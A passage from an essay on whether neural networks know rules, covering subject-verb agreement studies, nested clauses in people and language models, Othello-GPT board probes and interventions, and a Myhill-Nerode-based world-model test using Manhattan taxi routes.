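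Linzen and colleagues also tried training on sentences with nouns between the subject and the verb. This reduced the error rate with one attractor from 4.1% to 3.0%, but helped only a little with more attractors. Networks trained only to predict the next word did much worse, and fell below chance on the hardest sentences, so the researchers concluded that such training was not enough to teach agreement. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) describes later experiments that contradicted this conclusion. Gulordava and colleagues trained LSTMs only on next-word prediction and found high accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian.

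### Units that carry number

Some of these networks have parts that seem to do what the rule requires. Linzen and colleagues compared sentence beginnings such as "The toys of the boy" and "The toys that the boy". The next verb should agree with "toys" in the first but with "boy" in the second. One unit in their LSTM tracked the grammatical number of "toys" through the first phrase. In the second, it reset at "that" and then tracked the number of "boy".

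The same unit was less reliable over longer stretches. In "The houses that the man from the office across the street", the next verb should be singular to agree with "man". The network's prediction was correct just after "man" but drifted back to the plural as more words followed and the unit's signal faded. Another unit still marked that the sentence was inside a clause. The network seems to have identified the right subject and then lost that information, but nobody restored the fading signal to test whether the prediction would recover.

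*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, 2020) reports that, in an LSTM trained only to predict words, a very small set of specialised units handled agreement with both nearby and distant subjects.

Researchers have since intervened on transformers. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces a complete path from subject to predicted verb in the model Pythia-1b, and reports that a sparse circuit accounts for most of the model's agreement behaviour. As training progressed, it took fewer neurons to control agreement, and the attention head that moved most of the number information changed. The mechanism inside a network can therefore change while its answers stay similar.

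Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied a smaller relative, Pythia-70M. They found that features for singular nouns and verbs were less effective than the corresponding plural features, and they suggest that the model marks only plurals and treats the singular as the default. This might help explain why people make many more errors when the attractor is plural, since only a plural attractor would add a misleading mark. But people may not necessarily store number as Pythia does, and the LSTM tested in 2016 showed only a slight difference of this kind.

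A single direction in a network's activity may also encode grammatical number. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes an intervention for models ranging in size from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-32B. It reverses the activity along one direction and leaves the rest unchanged, only where the model is likely to produce "is", "are", "was" or "were". If this switches the verb from singular to plural across many unrelated sentences, those sentences share a mechanism in the sense Davies required for tacit knowledge.

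### Why people get credit for rules they break

English lets speakers put one clause in the middle of another, as in "The mouse that the cat bit died". Linguists call this centre embedding. Doing it twice gives "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", which is grammatical but very hard to follow. It means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died.

People's failures could mean that their grammar permits only one such clause. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025) explains why linguists have preferred a different account since Victor Yngve's work in 1960 and George Miller and Chomsky's in 1963. On this account, the grammar doesn't limit nesting but working memory does, because the reader has to hold "mouse", "cat" and "dog" in mind and then match them to the verbs in reverse order.

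The memory account explains several things that a limit in the grammar would not. The difficulty grows with each added clause instead of appearing suddenly at a threshold, and it depends on details irrelevant to the rule, such as whether the innermost subject is a pronoun. People find nested sentences hard, whereas they simply reject "John ate apple the". With more time, they can often work out a sentence they misread at first.

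A low score under time pressure is weak evidence that someone lacks the rule. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) gave people sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat" and asked whom the student liked. People saw each word for 0.4 seconds, couldn't go back, and had five seconds to answer. They answered only 32.3% of these questions correctly. Many would presumably have done better with the sentence on paper and a pencil to pair up nouns and verbs.

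### Comparing people and networks fairly

Transformers once seemed to do much worse than people on nested clauses. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes experiments in which Lakretz and colleagues tested seven transformers, five versions of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa. All were nearly perfect on sentences like "The keys that the man holds are for his car". When the researchers added three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", accuracy on the inner verb fell below chance, so random noise can't explain the result. People also make more errors on long nested sentences, but they stay above chance, according to *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021).

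Andrew Lampinen objected that the comparison was uneven because the people had received instructions for the task, while the models had been given only the beginnings of sentences. In experiments published in 2024, he put two or eight example sentences in the prompt of a language model called Chinchilla. Lappin reports that with two examples, a version with 7 billion weights did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. A version with 70 billion weights did better than people on almost all the nested structures. Both improved further with eight examples. Lampinen noted that the two-example prompt contained less information than people had received.

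Chaz Firestone had made the general case in a 2020 paper on human–machine comparisons. According to *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023), he and Lampinen both hold that researchers must control the conditions under which both people and machines perform. If only one side receives practice, a difference in scores may come from the practice.

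It is less clear that the examples merely helped Chinchilla use a rule it already had. Two sentences seem far too few to teach English agreement from scratch, but they could show a model which kind of continuation the tester wants, or help it copy a pattern. Lampinen's models were also larger than GPT-2, so the examples may not explain the whole improvement over the earlier results. Amouyal and colleagues ran a cleaner test, using examples of the task that didn't contain the structure in question. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 answered 98% of their questions about doubly nested clauses correctly.

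The models could use the entire sentence while they answered, but people had to rely on memory. GPT-5's score of 98%, compared with 32.3% for people, is therefore poor evidence that it knows the rule better than English speakers do. Its score does show that doubly nested clauses are no longer a general weakness of language models.

### Asking a model or measuring its probabilities

A tester can ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, or compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences of a minimal pair. These sentences differ only in the feature of interest, as in "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The two methods sometimes lead to opposite conclusions.

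In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT whether each of 80 sentences was grammatical. The sentences covered eight grammatical phenomena, and each question was repeated ten times. Average accuracy was 57.2%. The models answered "yes" 74.7% of the time, so they did well on grammatical sentences and badly on ungrammatical ones. They also changed their answers when asked again. Dentella and colleagues argued that models should be at least as consistent as people because they do not suffer from fatigue or distraction.

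Models can also be inconsistent for reasons unrelated to grammar. Dentella and colleagues used default settings, which usually make a model's word choice partly random. This randomness may have caused some of the changed answers, but it could hardly explain the strong preference for "yes".

Hu and Levy had warned against drawing conclusions from this kind of question, because answering it requires a model to know what "grammatical" means and report a judgement, as well as handle the sentence. They compared models' answers with their probabilities in six models and found that the probabilities generally gave equal or better results. The two measures also agreed less as the question moved further from plain word prediction.

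In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) re-examined the 80 sentences by building a minimal pair for each. The models scored at or near ceiling on every phenomenon except centre embedding, where people had scored only 47.1%. The probabilities the models assigned also predicted which sentences people would accept. When they were given the same prompt as people, which asked for one of two letters, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but one model. The two GPT-3 versions remained near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people.

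Some of the supposed human errors may not have been errors. Of the people tested, 43% accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had labelled ungrammatical. Hu and colleagues think speakers really differ about whether such sentences are grammatical. If so, there is no single rule that these people could have broken.

Ziv and colleagues have a deeper objection to using probabilities, which is that a sentence can be correct but unlikely, like the one about the mouse, or incorrect but fairly likely, like "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". Minimal pairs reduce this problem because the two sentences share nearly all their words. But the model passes even if it prefers the right sentence by a tiny margin, and Ziv and colleagues point out that the preference might come from a flawed approximation to the rule. The LSTM that rarely failed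 without attractors shows that this is possible.

Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences gives evidence about whether it has tacit knowledge of a rule, provided the pairs include hard cases. Asking the model whether a sentence is grammatical also tests whether it can make explicit judgements. Someone who wants a model to correct essays needs it to judge sentences well when asked, so good results on the probability comparison won't be enough.

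### Whether a network has a competence of its own

Hu and Levy suggest that a model's probabilities could count as its competence and its answers to questions as its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects any such division. In a 2023 paper that Hu and Levy quote, he writes that when language models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". They interpret his reason as being that the weights and the preceding text completely determine a model's probabilities for the next word. A person who misreads a sentence can recover with more time, but Katzir thinks more time doesn't help a model. Ziv and colleagues, including Katzir, restate the objection for more recent models.

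A deterministic system can still have a competence separate from its performance. Suppose a computer program matches nouns to verbs in nested clauses. It adds each noun to a list, and when it reaches a verb, it removes the most recent noun and pairs the two. If the list has room for only three nouns, the program will fail on the fourth, in the same way every time. But an engineer could make the list longer without changing the matching procedure. The procedure is the program's competence, and the length of the list limits its performance.

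Researchers have to find out whether a trained network has separate parts for the procedure and the list, and if so which is which, because the parts are not labeled. Ziv and colleagues themselves acknowledge that studying the internals of language models might eventually uncover a notion of correctness there.

More reasoning also changes some models' answers. Amouyal and colleagues tested garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards a wrong interpretation. After "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", for example, they asked whether the man hunted the deer. The grammar doesn't imply that he did, but only 13.3% of people gave the expected answer, "no". GPT-5 got 32% of these questions right at a low reasoning effort setting and 87% at a high one. On the three other types of garden-path sentence, it scored between 45% and 65% at the low setting and between 81% and 94% at the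 high one.

Katzir could reply that the model wrote extra text, which became new input to the same calculation. That is true, but a person who works through a sentence on paper also produces something new to read. Between the two tests, the model's weights stayed the same and it received no grammar instruction.

### A test for a slip

The case for excusing people depends on evidence about memory, which linguists can check separately from grammar. A similar standard for networks would have four parts. When there is evidence that a system has a rule, an error counts as a slip if:

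- researchers can identify a limit on the system that is independent of the rule;
- errors become more frequent as a task puts more strain on that limit;
- most of the errors disappear when someone lifts the limit without teaching the rule;
- the same limit causes similar errors in tasks that don't involve the rule.

The first condition stops a defender from inventing a limit whose only evidence is the error itself. The second and third test whether the limit causes the errors. Without the fourth, a defender could propose a "nested-clause memory" that affects only nested clauses, which would be hard to tell from an incomplete rule.

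People's trouble with nested clauses meets all four conditions. The same memory limits also make people forget items from a long list of numbers, a task that involves no relative clauses. Hu and Levy mention a 2022 study in which Hahn and colleagues tested the second condition in reverse. When they degraded a language model's record of the preceding words, the model began to reproduce human behaviour on complex nested sentences.

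The fading unit in the 2016 LSTM is a promising case because it suggests a specific limit, and the prediction went wrong as the unit's signal weakened. The next step would be to hold the unit at its earlier value. If that restored the correct prediction, the network would meet the third condition for that sentence. Distance alone can't be the limit, because the network's accuracy fell little over gaps of up to 15 words when no other nouns intervened.

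GPT-5's errors on garden-path sentences fit the third condition well if the proposed limit is the amount of reasoning. The evidence is less consistent for other models. Extra reasoning lowered the smallest Qwen model's average score by 25.7 percentage points, and the 8-billion-parameter version got worse on two kinds of garden-path sentence but better on nested clauses. Because longer reasoning can add errors as well as remove them, researchers have to test its effect on each model separately.

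The one-layer adder fails the third condition because only a larger network eliminated its missed carries, even though they may look like the result of limited memory. The 1986 network's error "ated" fails the first condition because nobody identified a limit that could have caused it.

### Why unfamiliar content is not an excuse

A model might fail only because a sentence describes something strange. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tests the effect of strange content with pairs of sentences that have the same structure but differ in plausibility. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" describes a familiar event, while "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail" describes an unusual one. The sentences nest up to six clauses, and models including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered questions of varying difficulty about who did what.

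| Nested clauses | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with extended thinking | Implausible, with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

When Claude doesn't use extended thinking, its score on plausible sentences overstates its grasp of grammar. Someone who knows that dogs chase cats can often guess the answer without analysing the sentence. At six levels, Claude's score fell by almost 38 percentage points when the sentences no longer allowed such guesses.

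Unfamiliar content fails the first condition because it is not independent of the rule. English grammar links a subject to its verb whatever the two words mean, so the rule covers sentences about mailmen who seat waiters. A mechanism that works only on familiar content covers fewer cases than the rule does. Berko used invented words for the same reason, since a child who could form only familiar past tenses might have memorised them.

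An error doesn't count as a slip just because the case is unfamiliar. Otherwise, a system that calls 1900 a leap year could count as knowing the Gregorian leap-year rule, and a chess program that makes illegal moves in unusual positions could count as knowing the rules of chess.

Claude's errors on deeply nested sentences may still count as slips, but only if the depth of nesting explains them. With one nested clause, Claude handled implausible sentences nearly as well as ordinary ones. With six, extended thinking raised its score on implausible sentences to 91.9%. These results suggest that Claude could match subjects to verbs without help from their meaning. Its errors on implausible sentences suggest that it relied more on plausibility when the structure was too complex to handle in a quick answer.

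Extended thinking lowered Claude's score from 95.0% to 82.5% on medium-difficulty questions about implausible sentences with one nested clause. It helped DeepSeek's and Google's models more with plausible sentences than with implausible ones, so there is less reason to excuse their errors. Madhusudan and colleagues also found no consistent effect of plausibility in people, but they tested only 24 volunteers, each on a single sentence.

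Misidentifying a word can sometimes excuse a system's error. Linzen and colleagues' network predicted a plural verb after "The ship that the player drives", which contains no plural noun. They suspected that it had mistaken "drives" for a plural noun, as in "long drives". If so, the network may have had the agreement rule and applied it to the wrong word. A tester could replace "drives" with a verb that can't be a noun and see whether the error disappears.

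## Othello-GPT: reading a game's rules from inside a network

A network has to keep track of information from before the last few words to make a verb agree with a distant subject. The board game Othello presents a similar problem, but its rules are short and every position has an exact answer.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, each playing one colour. The game starts with four discs in the centre. A player may place a disc only on an empty square, and only if it traps one or more opposing discs in an unbroken row, column or diagonal between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

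Suppose A4 is empty, B4 and C4 hold black discs, and D4 holds a white one. White may play A4, which turns B4 and C4 white. If D4 were empty, the move would be legal only if it flipped discs along another line from A4. A list of moves shows where each disc was placed but not its current colour, which may have changed several times, so a network given only the list can't read the legal moves directly from it.

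### Twenty million games without a board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with about 25 million weights, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. Each game was a list of moves, with each of the 60 playable squares treated as a word. The lists did not specify which squares were next to each other or that there was a board.

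When Othello-GPT was trained on random games, its top-ranked next move in games it had not seen was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%. A version trained on about 140,000 games between strong human players made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. A coherence test in the next section shows a further difference between this version and the one trained on random games.

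Such accuracy requires a lot of data. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the same games. All seven had error rates below 0.1% when trained on the full set of random games. With 2 million games, GPT-2, the same type of model as Othello-GPT, still had an error rate of 10.4%, whereas a person can learn the rule from a paragraph. The models also did worse when they had to produce two moves at once, with error rates between 2.8% and 6.2%.

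### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the network's activity. Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activity, were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer and can do some calculation of their own, were wrong on as few as 1.7%. On an untrained network, nonlinear probes were wrong on about 26%.

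The linear probes had failed because they were trained to read each disc's colour rather than whose disc it was. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each square as belonging to the player about to move ("mine"), belonging to the opponent ("yours") or empty. Linear probes trained on these labels were right on up to 99.6% of squares. The activity that marks a disc as "mine" stands for black at one move and usually for white at the next, so no fixed weighted sum of the activity gives the colour. The network can use the same computation to check moves for both players, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, not on that player's colour.

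A researcher who stopped at the first linear probe might have concluded that the network barely tracked the board. Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

Both groups also edited the network's internal representation of the board. Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise have used the unedited board again. Nanda and colleagues only had to add the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activity. Both groups then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed.

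| Edit to one square | Average errors after the edit | Errors if predictions had stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Changed disc, board reachable in play (Li and colleagues) | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Changed disc, board unreachable in play (Li and colleagues) | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Changed colour, by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Removed disc, by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.02 | 2.73 |
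| Changed square in the second half of the game (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.11 | 1.99 |

This is strong evidence that the network uses the board representation that the probes read. Editing one square changes the predictions for all the moves that depend on it, as the revision test for tacit knowledge requires. But the researchers edited the position, not the rule. Their experiments show that many predictions share a representation of the board, which is part of a world model (an internal representation of a domain's states and how one leads to another). Whether those predictions also share a single mechanism for flanking remains untested by these edits.

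Boards that no legal game can reach are a useful edge case because the network can't have memorised what to do on them. But each edit changes only one square, so most lines on the edited board look like those in ordinary games. A network with a separate detector for each line would probably pass this test too.

Nanda and colleagues also found signs that the network has a second way of predicting legal moves. If it always computed the board first, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about move 30, the moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end of the game. This was true even when the researchers checked only the discs that made each move legal. Late in a game, few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves, so a shortcut such as "empty and surrounded by discs" may often be enough. Editing the network's internal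 board still changed its predictions at this stage, which suggests that it uses both methods together.

### What single neurons detect

In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues studied how the network works out the board and concluded that it had learned a bag of heuristics. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just moved to A4.

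In the example with two black discs, the neuron is right. After White plays A4, the discs on B4, C4 and D4 are all white, and it is Black's turn, so they are "theirs". But the neuron is a heuristic, because it doesn't check who owned B4 and C4 or whether D4 holds a disc. If D4 were empty and White had played A4 to flip discs up the column, B4 and C4 would stay black, and the neuron would push the record of all three squares the wrong way until something else in the network corrected it.

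The network's design helps explain why it would use such guesses. A person could replay the game and flip the discs after each move. Nanda and colleagues note that a network working this way would need 60 layers, one for each move in the longest game. Othello-GPT has only eight, so it has to combine a lot of evidence in parallel.

Singh and colleagues studied how the network then gets from the board to the legal moves. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how active the neuron will be. In the layer they numbered 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a move legal, such as C0 being empty, D1 being "theirs" and E2 being "mine" (coordinates count from zero). These squares lie on a diagonal, so a disc placed on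 C0 would trap the one on D1.

Unlike the guess about A4, this pattern guarantees that C0 is a legal move. Its only limitation is that C0 may also be legal because of other lines, which other neurons have to detect. A neuron that detects this pattern is better described as "partial" than "heuristic", at least if it matches the pattern closely.

To test whether the network relied on these neurons, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each of the 60 squares, either of which would make a move there legal. They switched off the neurons for one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern held with positions where only the other did. The probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 28.7% of cases where the switched-off pattern held, and in 9.4% of cases where the other did. Leaving out the squares around the centre widened the gap to 34.4% versus 7.9%.

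The neurons therefore contribute to the moves their descriptions pick out. But in most positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without them, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their account misses other mechanisms. Their decision trees could check only four conditions in a row, while a line with three trapped discs has five squares to check. The method is weakest on long lines, which are rare in play, as long carries are in addition.

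### Registering an illegal move

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, divide illegal moves into three kinds: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one that traps nothing, and making a move that would be legal only for the opponent. They had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games, sampling each move from the model's own probabilities.

The reported probability of an illegal move stayed low, reaching 7.1% at move 58. An appendix explains that this figure is the risk accumulated over the game so far, not the risk at that move alone. Cumulative risk tends to rise even if every move is equally safe. By a direct count, 11.5% of the games contained an illegal move, which works out at about 0.2% per move.

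That is still around twenty times the rate that Li and colleagues found, mainly because they counted only the network's most probable move. Othello-GPT gives illegal moves a little probability, so sampling 58 moves in a row will sometimes produce one.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the network's activity shows that a move is illegal. They took games of legal play, replaced one move with an illegal one, and trained a linear probe on the activity at that point. On new games, the probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. A probe that also classified the kind of violation was right 77.6% of the time, and did worst on moves to occupied squares, which seem the easiest kind to check. The network's activity also tended to change less than usual after an illegal move. A score based on this, which needed no labelled examples, ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68%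 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The order of events doesn't support the claim that the network knows a move is illegal and makes it anyway. The network assigns its probabilities before the move is on the list, and the probe reads the activity afterwards. The network may therefore register the error only after making it, as a chess player can notice a blunder a moment later. The researchers also chose the illegal moves for the probe, and the network's own mistakes may be exactly the cases where its activity shows nothing wrong.

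The network's information about illegal moves could also reflect little more than unfamiliarity, since the training games contained no illegal moves. Comparing illegal moves with legal moves that were very rare in training would help separate the two explanations. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work, so we don't know whether the network uses this information.

Even if the network detected that a move was illegal before making its prediction, it would still give the move some probability, because the formula that turns its scores into probabilities never yields exactly zero. If this leftover probability is spread thinly over all illegal squares, most of the errors come from drawing moves at random. Those errors could reasonably be called slips, since always taking the most probable move would remove most of them without teaching the network anything about Othello. If the probability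 is concentrated on a few patterns, such as long lines with no disc at the far end, the network probably lacks a reliable check for those patterns. We can't distinguish these two cases using averages over 1,000 games.

### Probes that learn the task

A powerful probe may compute a property itself. In Othello, it could do this by replaying the game from the list of moves.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this danger. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the language model ELMo. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. Because the labels were arbitrary, a probe could succeed only by memorising them.

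| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Nonlinear, one extra layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes score about equally well on parts of speech, but the nonlinear one could learn almost anything about the words, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's scores on the real task and the control task its selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a research review, still presents control tasks as the baseline for judging a probe.

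The Othello evidence answers this objection fairly well. The nonlinear probes did badly on an untrained network, so they could not replay the game from just any record of the moves. Nanda and colleagues got better results with linear probes, which have much less power to work out a board for themselves. The edits also made the network's predictions follow the probes' readings, which there would be no reason to expect if the probes had merely learned to replay games. The evidence is weaker for legality, because although the probe for illegal moves is linear, nobody has shown that changing what it reads changes what the network does.

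### Matching a network to an algorithm

Interventions have a similar weakness when researchers use them to show that a network follows a particular algorithm. Researchers usually pick a step in the algorithm and find the corresponding part of the network's activity by training a mapping between the two. They then run the network on one input, but replace that part of the activity with its value from a run on another input. If the output changes as it would under the algorithm, that part of the activity matches the step.

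Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a mapping with no limit on its complexity can match any network to any algorithm for the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task and that its activity preserves all the information in the input.

One task Sutter and colleagues used was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". An algorithm for this task checks whether the first or second person named is the giver, then outputs the other name. With a flexible mapping, they matched this algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

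So a perfect match shows little unless the mapping is restricted. Researchers often require it to be linear, but Sutter and colleagues point out that networks may store some information nonlinearly, and they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Their theorem shows that a mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

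This affects the Othello edits less than it might seem. The flexible mappings were trained to make the network's outputs agree with the algorithm, so any route to the right output would do. The Othello probes were trained only to read the board, yet the network produced the right moves when researchers changed the board state the probes read. Adding a single direction is also about as simple as an edit can be.

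More than one explanation can meet even strict criteria. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler steps compute this function. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks separately for "first only" and "second only", and accepts either.

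The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to search exhaustively for parts that could each perform the whole task alone. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. They also started with two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them perfectly to the network's activity, with at least one for each algorithm. Larger networks had more explanations, but training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number.

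Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys, and suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each lets us predict and control the network. When we ask whether a network has a rule, the importance of having several explanations depends on how they differ. All of these explanations describe correct ways to compute "exclusive or", so their differences give no reason to deny that the network has that rule. The difference would matter more if one explanation of Othello-GPT involved a general check for flanking and another involved hundreds of separate detectors, because we would then have different expectations about which cases the network might miss.

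### Nine hundred and sixty lines

On a board of fixed size, the rule for legal moves can be written as a finite list of lines. Each line starts at an empty square, passes over one or more opposing discs and ends at one of the player's own. Counting every direction and length, there are 960 lines from the 60 playable squares, or 16 per square on average. A move is legal if and only if at least one line from its square is complete. A network with a perfect detector for each line would therefore identify the legal moves on any correctly recorded board, including boards that no game has reached.

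There is a good argument that such a network has the rule. A programmer would write the rule as a short loop that steps outwards from a square in each direction, and a computer running it would make one small local check after another. A chip that made all the checks at once would look like a mass of separate detectors, but it would still implement the rule. Othello-GPT has to work in parallel too, so separate detectors may be how a network of this kind implements the rule.

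However, the chip's designer derived all 960 checks from one description, so none will be missing if the description is right. As far as anyone has shown, Othello-GPT had to learn its checks from examples of the lines themselves. Only 36 of the 960 lines stretch across the whole board and trap six discs. If the network never learned one of these, its overall score would hardly change, and its skill with the other 959 lines might not help it handle the missing one.

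The two would also need different edits if the rule changed. If diagonals no longer counted, a programmer could delete four directions from the loop, but an engineer working on a network with separate detectors would have to find and disable the detectors for 328 lines. Under Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge, the board that the detectors all read is a common cause, but there is no evidence yet that they also share a general check for flanking.

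Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish three grades of understanding in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. A model has *conceptual* understanding when one internal feature connects different appearances of the same thing. It has *state-of-the-world* understanding when it links such features into facts and tracks how they change. It has *principled* understanding when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact mechanism that connects them. They expect the higher grades to coexist with cruder heuristics in the same model, and recommend asking which mechanism performs a particular task instead of ranking the model as a whole.

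Othello-GPT's record of the board fits the second grade well, even though the network seems to build that record partly from guesses. The third grade is harder to apply, because "compact" depends on the comparison. The board can be filled with discs and gaps in up to 7 × 10²⁹ ways, so 960 detectors are extremely compact compared with a list of positions, but bulky compared with a one-sentence rule. Beckmann and Queloz's account describes this intermediate case better than a choice between understanding and mimicry does, but a system at any grade could still be missing a line.

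I think a complete set of reliable detectors would justify saying that a network knows which moves are legal on this board, but not that it knows the flanking rule in general, which also applies to a board of 100 squares. For Othello-GPT, even the narrower claim depends on whether its set is complete, which a low error rate on random games can't establish.

Since there are only 960 lines, researchers could test each one in many positions where no other line makes the move legal. They could also train a new network without any game in which a particular line traps discs. When Li and colleagues withheld one opening, they removed a quarter of the possible games, but the remaining games almost certainly contained every line. If the new network accepted legal moves along the missing line, its detectors would have to share a rule that isn't tied to particular squares. If it failed only on that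 line, it would seem to have learned each line separately.

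## Directions in Manhattan and the orbits of planets: accurate predictions without a coherent model

Different sequences of Othello moves can lead to the same board with the same player to move. The rules then allow the same continuations after both sequences, so a network that has learned the rules should treat them alike. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test based on this idea. Unlike the probes and interventions on Othello-GPT, the test needs only a network's outputs, and it examines long continuations as well as single moves.

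### Histories and states

The test applies to any domain that a finite automaton can describe. A finite automaton has a limited number of states and a fixed table that lists the result of each step from each state, which is either a new state or a rejection. For a taxi with a fixed destination, the states are intersections and the steps are turns. A turn north leads to the next intersection in that direction, or to a rejection if no street runs that way.

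The test is based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s. Two histories are equivalent if the rules allow exactly the same continuations after both. The theorem is that a finite automaton can describe a domain if and only if grouping equivalent histories together gives a finite number of groups, and that the smallest such automaton has one state for each group. In that automaton, histories that lead to the same state share all their continuations, and any two different states differ in at least one allowed continuation.

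That continuation may be very long, so single moves are a poor guide. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. Suppose each column has room for 1,000 discs and a model picks columns at random. A column can contain from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of boards with no full column, where every move is legal, is (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%. The model therefore picks a legal move in over 99% of states without any information about the board. If two boards have at most 500 discs in every column, any sequence of 500 moves is legal on both.

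Vafa and colleagues prove that a network giving exactly the right set of legal next steps after every history would have recovered the whole automaton. But the Connect-4 model shows that a network can get the next steps nearly right while its states are far from correct. Vafa and colleagues propose two measures that avoid this problem.

*Compression* tests whether the network accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the network after one history and check whether it also accepts them after the other. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. A pair of histories fails if the network rejects any of the 30, and the score is the share of pairs that pass.

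*Distinction* tests whether the network treats two histories differently when they lead to different states. The shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not from the other form the boundary between them. Recall is the share of this true boundary that the network reproduces, accepting the continuation after one history and rejecting it after the other. Precision is the share of the network's own boundary that belongs to the true one. The random Connect-4 model gives the same answers after all histories, so it passes every compression test, but its distinction recall is zero.

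### Taxi rides through Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues used New York taxi records and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence contained an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, with no coordinates. They trained networks on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks.

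The networks looked excellent by the usual standards. When given two intersections that had not been paired in training, the shortest-path network found the shortest route 97% of the time. The next turn that each network ranked highest was nearly always legal, and a probe could usually read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activity.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
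|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
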